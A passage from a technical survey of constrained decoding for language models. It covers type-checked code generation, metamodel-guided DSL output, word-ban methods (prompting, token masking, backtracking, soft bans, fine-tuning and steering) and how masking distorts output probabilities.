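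Few programs are likely to need the types that this shortcut skips. The checker leaves bigger gaps by not supporting user-defined types, nearly all imports, and forward references, which are uses of a function before its definition. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 427,000 in the official TypeScript compiler.

Each check is slow, so the software draws a token and checks only that one. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token drawn was acceptable 99.4% of the time. When Mündler and colleagues checked the whole vocabulary at every step, every task exceeded its five-minute limit. Checking only drawn tokens raised the median time per task by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

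### The 2025 results

When the models wrote programs from scratch, the number of programs that failed to compile fell by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass their tests, rose much less. The table shows results for four of the six models.

| Model | HumanEval, unconstrained | HumanEval, types | MBPP, unconstrained | MBPP, types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
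| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 76.3% | 76.6% |

Across all the models, functional correctness rose by a relative 3.5% for programs written from scratch, 5% for programs translated from Python, and 37% for repairs of programs that had failed to compile. Repair scores started low. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, went from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval.

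For these figures, Mündler and colleagues first let the model write each program without the constraint, and generated it again with the constraint only if it failed to compile. They did this to emulate a checker that covers all of TypeScript, because theirs covers only part of it. This procedure also meant that the checker could not spoil a program that already compiled. For Qwen2.5 32B, 21 programs compiled only after the second attempt, and 15 of them passed their tests. The researchers did not compare this with a second attempt without the constraint, so some of the gain may come from simply trying again.

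Even the second attempt sometimes failed. CodeLlama 34B started to write `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The checker steered it to `.toString`, and the model then chained string operations until it reached the limit.

### The same checker, always on

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker on the same six models at three temperatures, repeating each run ten times. They generated about 104,000 programs, half with the checker running from the first token and half with it off. Each program was limited to 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. The table gives the results at temperature 0.1, and its last column combines the runs that hit either limit with the checker on.

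| Model and benchmark | Passes tests, off | Passes tests, on | Compiles, off | Compiles, on | Hits a limit, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B, HumanEval | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B, HumanEval | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
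| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% | 96.4% | 87.5% | 4.8% |

In every row, functional correctness was higher with the checker off. This was also true at the two higher temperatures, though two of the differences were not statistically significant. Without the checker, almost no run hit a limit.

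The losses have more than one cause. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, about seven of the ten points lost correspond to programs that no longer compiled. Some of these ran into a limit, and the checker itself crashed on others, a software fault that could presumably be fixed. For Gemma 2 9B, as many programs compiled with the checker as without it, but the share that passed their tests fell by eight points. The checker had mostly turned working programs into programs that compiled but did the wrong thing.

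### How rejecting good programs does harm

One HumanEval task is to count the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) up to `n`. Without a constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote a loop that called `isPalindrome(i)`, then defined `isPalindrome` below it. This is legal TypeScript and a common way to arrange a program.

The checker does not support forward references, so the model could not call `isPalindrome` before defining it. The checker allowed `is`, because TypeScript has a built-in function called `isNaN`, but rejected `Palindrome`, so the model wrote `isNaN` instead. That function tests whether a value is "not a number", so it returns false for every `i` in the loop. The model later tried to supply the missing logic in a helper called `isN`, but nothing called it, so the program passed the type checker but was useless. In other runs, the same substitution caused the model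 to repeat itself until it reached a limit.

The constraint still allowed many correct solutions, such as ones that defined `isPalindrome` first. But the model had already started the loop without defining it when the checker intervened, and a mask can only restrict what comes next.

Biagiola and colleagues checked how common the problem is by taking 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without a constraint and that the official compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. They also measured how probable each finished program was according to the model itself. If a program has $n$ tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, the measure is

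$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

and a higher value means a less probable text. At temperature 0.1, programs written under the constraint were significantly less probable on 22% of tasks and significantly more probable on only 2%. The runs that hit a limit were the least probable of all.

Theory gives a reason to blame the rejections. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking never lowers the chance of a correct answer that the constraint allows, because rescaling never lowers the probability of a surviving token. When outputs are sampled, masking can therefore reduce accuracy only if it forbids correct outputs, or if the software crashes or runs out of time.

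A checker could support forward references by accepting an unknown name and backtracking if no definition appears. Biagiola and colleagues point out that backtracking slows generation and, if it happens often enough, is no better than rejection sampling.

### Training the model to fit the checker

If the checker rejects some of a model's programs, the model can be trained to write ones that pass. Biagiola and colleagues tried this with the weakest and strongest of their six models. For each model, they picked the tasks on which fewer than a tenth of its programs had passed the checker, about a quarter of each benchmark. They then fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, which generates programs and adjusts the weights to make rewarded ones more likely. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the checker and 0 if it didn't, whether or not it solved the task.

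| Model and benchmark | Checker on, before | Checker on, after | Checker off, before | Checker off, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

As intended, training raised the share of unconstrained HumanEval programs that would pass the checker from 72% to 92%, and far fewer constrained runs hit a limit. Qwen2.5 32B recovered about half of the score it had lost to the constraint on HumanEval, and about two thirds on MBPP. But no model scored higher with the constraint than without it. Gemma 2 2B's constrained and unconstrained scores tied on HumanEval only because the unconstrained one dropped, perhaps because the reward didn't depend on whether a program worked. The models also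 trained on some of the test tasks, so the improvement on new tasks could be smaller.

### A complete checker, and slightly incomplete ones

To isolate the effect of incompleteness, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format with lines such as `port = 8080`. Its syntax is regular enough for a complete checker. They then made incomplete versions of the checker, each forbidding one feature that no document needs. The figures show how often the model's document exactly matched the reference, over 100 tasks with ten runs each.

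| Checker | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Forbids comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Forbids dotted names | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| Forbids all optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Forbids the space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

In relative terms, the complete checker improved the smallest model by 54% and the 32-billion-parameter model by 2.5%, or one percentage point. The largest model already made almost no syntax errors and gained nothing.

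Forbidding one space before the equals sign reduced the largest model's score by 97%. The model could still have written `port= 8080`, which means the same thing, but 87% of its runs ended at the time limit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw something similar in JSON when a mask blocked the token that a model normally used for white space and a quotation mark. Forbidding every optional space did less damage to two of the three models than forbidding just this one, perhaps because `port=8080` is a more familiar style than `port= 8080`.

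The effect of a gap in the grammar depends on how often the model would have used the forbidden feature, and the size of the gap is a poor guide to that. For example, few models write comments in a short configuration file, but nearly all of them put a space before an equals sign.

Biagiola and colleagues still advise designers who must choose between a sound checker and a complete one to prefer the sound one, since only a sound checker guarantees valid output. Their own results fit this advice poorly. The TOML checker that helped is complete but not sound, because it accepts documents that define the same name twice, and the TypeScript checker that did harm was their example of a sound one.

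### The 2025 claims in the light of the 2026 tests

Mündler and colleagues showed that a type constraint can fix programs that would otherwise not compile, and later tests don't contradict that. Their broader conclusion, that type-constrained decoding consistently increases functional correctness, does not hold when the same checker runs on every program. The contrast is clearest for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 1. Its score rose from 79.6% to 81.8% in the 2025 procedure but fell from 81.5% to 74.7% with the checker always on.

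It makes sense for a developer who has a compiler to copy the 2025 procedure. The model first writes without the constraint, the compiler tests the result, and the constraint applies only to programs that fail. This requires some extra generation, but it keeps good programs that an incomplete checker would reject.

Better type checkers would help only a little in a popular language. At temperature 0.1, 98.1% of Qwen2.5 32B's unconstrained HumanEval programs already compiled, so even a perfect type checker could fix at most 1.9% of them. Current frontier models probably make even fewer compilation errors on tasks this short. Better checkers may help more in stricter or rarer languages. Mündler and colleagues cite compilation error rates of 18% to 39% in Rust for three leading models of the time, and 40% to 60% in OCaml and Haskell, though newer models have presumably improved on these.

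### Small languages and metamodels

A designer who also controls the programming language can make it simple enough to check completely. Li and colleagues did this with sLua, a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, which they used to generate new rules for a video game. No programmer reviews this code before it runs, so it has to be right the first time. In sLua, a variable's type comes before its value, so the checker rarely has to track several interpretations. The checker enforces the types and the game's list of available functions, and the model can still write every correct sLua program.

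Domain-specific languages, small languages for a single kind of task, suit this approach well. Chen, Babikian and Hernández López (2026) tested four of them in *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation*. One, CLEVR, expresses a question about a picture as a chain of steps. "What color is the cube?" becomes a program that takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the cubes, confirms that there is exactly one, and reads its colour.

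A grammar can enforce the notation for steps and arrows, but it can't ensure that the chain has no loops or that each step receives the kind of input it needs. Those rules come from a metamodel, which describes the objects a program may contain and how they may connect, and from some further conditions. Chen and colleagues use a grammar to mask individual tokens and a solver to check these rules. Whenever the model completes a step or an arrow, the software adds it to a graph of the program so far, and the solver determines whether any valid program contains that graph. If none does, the software discards the last step or arrow and the model tries again.

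| Model, on CLEVR | Valid: no constraint | Valid: grammar | Valid: metamodel | Right answer: no constraint | Right answer: grammar | Right answer: metamodel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.3% | 5.6% | 31.2% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 60.3% | 67.9% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.8% | 58.2% | 77.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9% | – | – | 82.2% | – | – |

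The grammar alone made the two larger models slightly worse, perhaps because it ruled out some harmless variation in how they wrote programs. The metamodel helped all three, but many programs were still invalid, partly because the software enforces only the grammar after 50 retries. GPT-5.5, with no constraint, did better than any of the constrained models, so a more capable model helped more here than a stricter decoder. Because of the retries, generation on CLEVR took about seven times as long as with the grammar alone for Qwen3-0.6B, but less than twice as long for Llama-3.3-70B.

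Chen and colleagues prove that their method never scores worse than the grammar alone, provided that invalid programs score zero and the solver is complete. If the grammar alone would produce a valid program, a complete solver rejects nothing, so the two methods produce the same text with the same random seed. If it would produce an invalid program, that program scores zero, and their method cannot score lower.

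In about 20,000 paired runs across the four languages, the metamodel improved the score 715 times and lowered it once. In that run, the model had given a step an ID number too large for the solver to store, so the solver rejected a valid program.

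## Banned words and phrases

A word ban needs only a list, not a grammar or type system. The easiest place for the list is the prompt, where OpenAI put one in 2026 for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had begun filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded such metaphors. GPT-5.5 started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. Willison (2026) reproduces the instruction, which starts "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the request. For a lasting fix, OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered the training data. It gave no figures for how well the instruction worked.

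### Why "do not say X" fails

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often such instructions fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" for the end of "spill the ___". Rana asked for exactly one English word, told the model not to use the natural one, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

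The failure rate depended on how likely the model was to say the word anyway. Let $P_0$ be the probability that it gives the word when nothing forbids it. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, 5% of answers contained the banned word. When it was 0.8 or more, 44% did. Rana fitted a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(2.95 - 2.76\,P_0)}$$

For a word with $P_0 = 0.1$, the exponent is 2.674 and the formula gives 1/15.5, or about 6%. For a word with $P_0 = 0.9$, the exponent is 0.466 and the formula gives 1/2.59, or about 39%. The instruction therefore makes a very likely word much less likely, but still often fails to prevent it. These failures matter because people mostly ban words that a model uses too much. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it.

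Rana then compared prompts on which the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban with prompts on which it didn't. Among prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the successes and by only 0.19 in the failures. The two groups diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There, the attention components, which bring in information from earlier text such as the instruction, lowered the word's score. The feed-forward components, which process each position separately, raised it. In the failures, the feed-forward components raised the score more and the attention components lowered it less.

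Rana tested whether these layers produce the instruction's effect by replacing their internal state with that from a run without the ban. Where the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the banned word's probability by as much as 0.38.

### When naming the word makes it likelier

In 27% of the failures Rana reports, the instruction raised the probability of the word it banned. It did the same in 13% of successes, so naming a word is a risk, but it doesn't explain most failures. In another 40% of failures, the probability fell by more than 0.1 but the word was still the most likely choice, and in the rest the probability barely changed.

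The increases mattered most for words the model was unlikely to say. Of 1,004 prompts with $P_0$ below 0.2, 62 failed, and the instruction raised the word's probability in those by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, it lowered the probability by 0.02. These changes roughly cancel out, so banning an unlikely word had almost no effect on its probability on average.

A comparison with successes ruled out another plausible explanation, that the model fails because it gives more attention to the banned word than to the words "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The first version of Rana's paper did not include this comparison.

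All these figures come from one small model giving one-word answers. The banned word was also the best answer, so the model could obey only by giving a worse one. In a longer reply, a model can rephrase to avoid the word, and current frontier models probably obey more often.

Earlier work had found the same effect in other small models. In *Revealing the Unwritten* (2023), Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues asked a three-billion-parameter model which red berries grow on small green bushes. "Raspberries" was not among its top three predictions. When they told the model not to use that word, it became the top prediction.

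In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 5,000 prompts that said "do not mention X" and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They report that the instruction often made X more likely, especially when the other text was about a related subject. However, their main measure compares X's probability soon after the instruction with its probability long after it, so some of the increase may come from the recent mention of X. Some of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, had never been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the largest, showed little or no increase.

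*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activations instead of their output. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect in these activations than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it. This fits Rana's results, in which the instruction usually suppressed the word, though often too weakly.

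Rewording the instruction may help. Rana suggests banning a category, as in "do not mention any cities", so that the prompt never names the unwanted word, but has not tested this. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models writing code followed more than 99% of instructions that matched their usual habits, with compliance 9.3 percentage points lower for instructions that went against them. The models also seemed to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y".

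### Three ways to enforce a ban

The simplest way to enforce a ban is for software to list the banned tokens before generation starts and mask them at every step. This works for a word that is a single token if the list includes every version of it, since a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space in front.

Words that span several tokens are harder to ban by masking. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a vocabulary might split into "cat" and "atonic". Masking "cat" prevents "catatonic", but also the word "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. Masking "atonic" only after "cat" spares those words, but a model that was about to write "catatonic" then has to continue from "cat".

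*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) compared bans on word fragments with bans on whole words in English-to-Czech translation. The software developed several candidate translations at once and dropped any that broke the ban, so a candidate stuck after a fragment like "cat" could lose to another. In one task, the strictest ban on fragments reduced translation quality from 0.599 to 0.476 on COMET, an automatic measure, while the strictest ban on whole words reduced it only to 0.577.

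Backtracking also avoids the fragment problem. The model writes without a mask while software scans the text for banned strings. When "catatonic" appears, the software returns to the point just before "cat", lowers the probability of "cat" at that position only, and samples again. The model might then write "motionless".

Backtracking can also enforce bans on phrases and sentence patterns. Paech and colleagues used it to remove every instance of the "It's not X, it's Y" construction from one model's writing. A list of banned tokens would not work here because every word in the pattern is harmless on its own.

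A soft ban is a form of backtracking that allows the word when there is no good alternative. When the banned string appears, the sampler (the software that draws tokens) reduces the probability of its first token according to a strength setting $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At $s = 1$ this divides the probability by ten billion, which is effectively a complete ban. At $s = 0.2$ it divides by 100. The sampler then discards any candidate that is much less probable than the best one. In Paech and colleagues' example, the cutoff is a tenth of the best candidate's probability.

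Suppose "tapestry" is on the list with $s = 0.2$, and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The soft ban reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as probable, so the sampler discards it and the model still writes "Tapestry". The software then ignores that instance to prevent an endless loop.

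In a story, the model might instead assign probabilities of 0.3 to "tapestry" and 0.2 to "web" (these numbers are invented). The same ban reduces the probability of "tapestry" to 0.003, far below the cutoff, so the model can't produce it.

The strength needs tuning. At $s = 0.4$, the probability of "Tapestry" in the essay would fall to 0.000099, and the model would usually write "Mural". But Paech and colleagues found that 0.4 worked best in their tests. That setting removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary writing and still allowed them when the prompt explicitly demanded them, presumably because the alternatives were then even less probable than "Mural" is here.

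A soft ban lets a model use a word where it fits but can't guarantee that the word won't appear elsewhere, so it suits words that are only sometimes unwelcome. For example, OpenAI found that most of its models' uses of "frog" were legitimate, and a complete ban would have blocked those too.

### Banning thousands of clichés

Paech and colleagues built their sampler to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. They had Gemma-3-12B write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared its word frequencies with those in human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the model's fiction as in the human writing. Variants of "voice barely above a whisper" were among the most overused phrases for 69% of the 67 models they examined.

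The experiment used lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. Gemma wrote 1,000 new stories under each condition, and GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100. Unmodified Gemma scored 67.8. Backtracking removed every banned pattern from the stories, even with the longest list, and the writing scored slightly higher than unmodified Gemma's.

Paech and colleagues judged masking tokens in advance unusable at 2,000 banned patterns, and at 8,000 the score fell to 28. The stories became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling mistakes. This is the "catatonic" problem on a large scale, because thousands of banned phrases begin with many common tokens, and masking those tokens also blocks them in other words and phrases.

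However, backtracking reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users need such long lists. Their software also generated text in chunks and checked each chunk only when it was complete, so it did more work than necessary.

Paech and colleagues tested only fiction and used a language model for the grading. They did not test a prompt instruction alongside the other methods.

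### Training the model on the sampler's corrections

The loss of speed is a reason to change the model itself. Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example. If the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess" and the next token is "Elara", the software records "Elara" as rejected and plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" as acceptable. Paech and colleagues fine-tune the model on these examples with a method they call Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO).

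For each acceptable token, let $\Delta$ be its score minus the score of the rejected token, before softmax. Training reduces the quantity

$$\log\left(1 + \exp(m - \Delta)\right)$$

which is large when the rejected token is ahead. The method gives this term less weight as $\Delta$ approaches the margin $m$, and none once it gets there. Two further terms penalize changes to the model's original scores. One applies strictly to tokens that are not in the example, and the other gives the example's own tokens some room to move.

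These limits are necessary because the banned tokens are often the ones the model is most likely to choose, and making them less likely takes large changes that can damage the rest of its output. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cutoff at the margin, writing quality fell to 19.6 and the model repeated single words. When they removed the limit on the example's own tokens, quality fell to 39.7.

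They compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The diversity column shows how varied the vocabulary is, with the unmodified model set at 100.

| Gemma-3-12B | Patterns on the list | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
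| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO also kept the model's scores on school mathematics and general knowledge within about three percentage points of the original model's. Llama-3.3-70B was more fragile, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which removed 66% of the banned patterns.

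A fine-tuned model avoids the slowdown because it needs no sampler, but it still writes some of the banned phrases. That is acceptable if the phrases are clichés, but probably not if one of them is a confidential name.

### Prompts, bans and steering in the game of Taboo

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with enforcement using the game of Taboo, in which one player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card and another tries to guess it. They transcribed 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-4b and gpt-oss-20b, for descriptions of up to 30 words. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without its reasoning step.

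Prompted models received the forbidden words along with an instruction to avoid them and any word with the same root. The token ban masked every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden root or began with a forbidden root, an average of 469 tokens per card. With backtracking, the software checked each completed word and went back if its root was forbidden.

The fourth method, activation steering, was available only for Gemma. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Candussio and colleagues found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and pushed the activations away from those features during generation. The prompt for these runs did not mention the forbidden words.

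A description broke the rules if it contained a forbidden word, a related form or the target word itself. The last column shows how often the target's first token was among Gemma's ten most probable guesses given the description.

| Model | Control | Obeys the rules | Contains the target | In Gemma's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | None | 34.0% | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| | Prompt | 91.2% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
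| | Token ban | 98.5% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| | Backtracking | 96.4% | 3.6% | 17.0% |
| | Steering | 55.7% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | None | 24.7% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| | Prompt | 72.2% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| | Token ban | 82.5% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| | Backtracking | 82.0% | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | None | 34.0% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| | Prompt | 97.4% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| | Token ban | 92.3% | 7.7% | 19.6% |
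| | Backtracking | 87.1% | 12.4% | 20.6% |

Decoding constraints worked better than prompt instructions for Gemma and for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did better with the instruction. It could work through the list of banned words before answering, and only about 1.5% of its prompted descriptions contained a banned word or a related form.

The constrained runs scored lower because they more often gave away the target word, which was not on the ban list. The token ban let through no forbidden words, and backtracking let through about as many as the prompt did. Adding the target to the list would be an obvious remedy, but Candussio and colleagues did not test this.

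The prompts may explain some of the leaks. Candussio and colleagues describe one prompt that lists the forbidden words and another that only asks for a description, but they don't say which they used in the constrained runs. The second would have given the model little indication that it was playing Taboo. The choice of prompt can't explain all the leaks, because gpt-oss-20b leaked the target more often under the bans than it did with the second prompt and no ban. When a mask removes the obvious related words, their probability shifts to the remaining words, including the target.

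Gemma also guessed the target more often from descriptions written under a ban than from prompted ones. Some of this could be because leaked targets are easier to guess, but Gemma's own descriptions leaked equally often under the prompt and the token ban, and the guessing rate for them still rose from 11.3% with the prompt to 17.5% with the ban. Candussio and colleagues think an instruction makes models overcautious and vague, while a ban forces them to find precise paraphrases. They also used gpt-oss-20b as a guesser, but it played so poorly that little can be concluded from its results.

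People guessed 38.1% of the targets from constrained descriptions, 31.0% from steered ones and 23.4% from prompted ones. There were only about 160 guesses, so the differences could be due to chance. All the models did much worse than people at describing the targets. One constrained description of semolina, for example, called it a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. When people wrote the descriptions, other people guessed 85% of the targets, and 95% when the descriptions were spontaneous.

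Both models are small by late-2026 standards, and the study covered only Italian. Its result for gpt-oss-20b still suggests that a word ban may do little for a model that reasons well.

### Strings, word forms and ideas

A checker can catch every violation of a rule such as "never write this exact string" without flagging anything else. But people who ban a word often want to ban something broader, which the model can still produce in a form that isn't on the list.

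A model blocked from writing a phrase sometimes changes the spelling instead. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested a decoding constraint that stopped models from copying passages of their training data word for word. The models often produced near copies, with misspellings, altered punctuation or an occasional synonym. They hadn't been told to make these changes, but once the constraint removed the exact continuation, a slight variation was the most probable text left.

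Inflected forms cause similar trouble in languages such as Czech, where a noun or verb has many endings. Jon and colleagues trained a translation model to avoid words listed after the sentence in its input. In the output, 9% of the banned words appeared in the listed form and another 25% appeared with a different ending, for a total of 34%. Training the model on word stems instead of full forms narrowed the gap between the count of listed forms and the count of all forms, but the total rose to 39% and translation quality fell.

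In the same study, a banned word reappeared with its spelling unchanged. The model had put a quotation mark in front of it, so the tokenizer split the word into different tokens from those on the list. Software can avoid this by checking the text instead of a fixed sequence of tokens. In the Taboo study, about 6% of the constrained descriptions switched to another language, where a list of banned Italian words has much less effect.

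Synonyms are harder to judge because they are sometimes what the user wants. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to a model's weights, tests whether a model can avoid "dog" but still convey the same facts, for instance by writing "canine". Players of the game Taboo likewise have to convey a word without saying it. But if the rule is meant to keep a product's price secret, paraphrasing the price is as bad as stating the number.

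A model that can't write one cliché may write another instead, so Paech and colleagues run their process at least twice, using the second round to look for clichés that emerged after the first ban.

A longer list catches more variants but also blocks more harmless text. One Taboo card listed the Italian exclamation *per la miseria* as forbidden. The software that built the token ban treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden roots and masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and the unrelated word *larghezza* ("width"). Backtracking avoided most of this damage because it checked only complete words.

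Steering comes closest to banning an idea, because it acts on the model's internal representation of a concept. But it was unreliable in the Taboo test, where a forbidden word appeared verbatim in 31% of the steered descriptions, compared with 52% with no control. Nearly half of the steered descriptions that people saw had also switched out of Italian.

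## How masking changes the model's probabilities

When a mask blocks a token, rescaling spreads that token's probability over the tokens still allowed at that position. Rejection sampling instead discards any invalid output and starts again, which spreads the lost probability over all valid outputs, including those that begin differently. Both methods allow the same outputs, but they can produce them at very different rates.

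### One rule, two distributions

Suppose a model writes strings of five bits and chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32. A rule requires any string that starts with 0 to continue with only 0s, which allows 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. The example comes from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

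The conditional distribution keeps the model's probabilities for valid outputs and rescales them once. The 17 valid strings were equally likely before rescaling, so each now has probability 1/17. Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution.

A mask works one token at a time. Both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first token, so the mask doesn't change the probabilities at the first step, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask blocks 1 at every remaining step, so the string can only become 00000.

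| String | No mask | Masked | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 other strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The checker in this example is sound and complete, so the distortion is not caused by the incomplete checkers that spoil TypeScript programs.

The general formula follows from the masking rule. Let $Z_t$ be the allowed mass at step $t$, meaning the total probability the model gives to the tokens that the mask leaves in place. Masking divides the probability of each chosen token by $Z_t$. For a valid output $x$ of $n$ tokens, the masked probability is therefore

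$$q(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{p(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$. For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16, and 1/32 divided by 1/16 is 1/2. For a string starting with 1, every allowed mass is 1 and nothing changes.

The conditional probability of the same output is $p(x)/V$, where $V$ is the total probability of all valid outputs, here 17/32. Since $V$ is the same for every output, conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. Masking instead divides $p(x)$ by the product of allowed masses, which differs between outputs. It therefore raises probability most for outputs that the model reaches only after the mask has blocked most of what it was likely to write.

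*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how bad this can be in practice. A model was completing `torch.` in a function meant to compute the rank of a matrix with PyTorch 2.0, a library for numerical code. Its first choice, at 57.44%, was `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer offers. Its second, at 19.21%, was the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which computes something else.

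The mask could not block the token `matrix` because some valid names start with it. After writing `matrix_`, the model put 99.59% of its probability on `rank`. The mask blocked that token, which left `power` as the most probable one. With the mask, `matrix_power` had a probability of 57.70% and the correct name had 20.12%, although without the mask the correct name was 96 times as probable as `matrix_power`.

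### What the mask leaves out

To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, the software would need to know how likely each candidate is to lead to a valid output. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. For a prefix $u$, let $c(u)$ be the chance that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued from $u$ without any constraint. The correct probability for the next token $v$ is then

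$$p(v \mid u, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v \mid u)\, c(uv)}{c(u)}$$

In the five-bit example, $c$ is 17/32 before the model has written anything, 1/16 after a first 0, and 1 after a first 1. The first token should therefore be 0 with probability (1/2 × 1/16) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a valid output cancels each $c$ against the next denominator. This leaves only the first denominator, $V$, so the product is $p(x)/V$.

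Masking in effect replaces $c$ with 1 wherever $c$ is above zero. A checker can establish that a prefix is viable, but even a perfect one can't determine how likely this model is to complete it.

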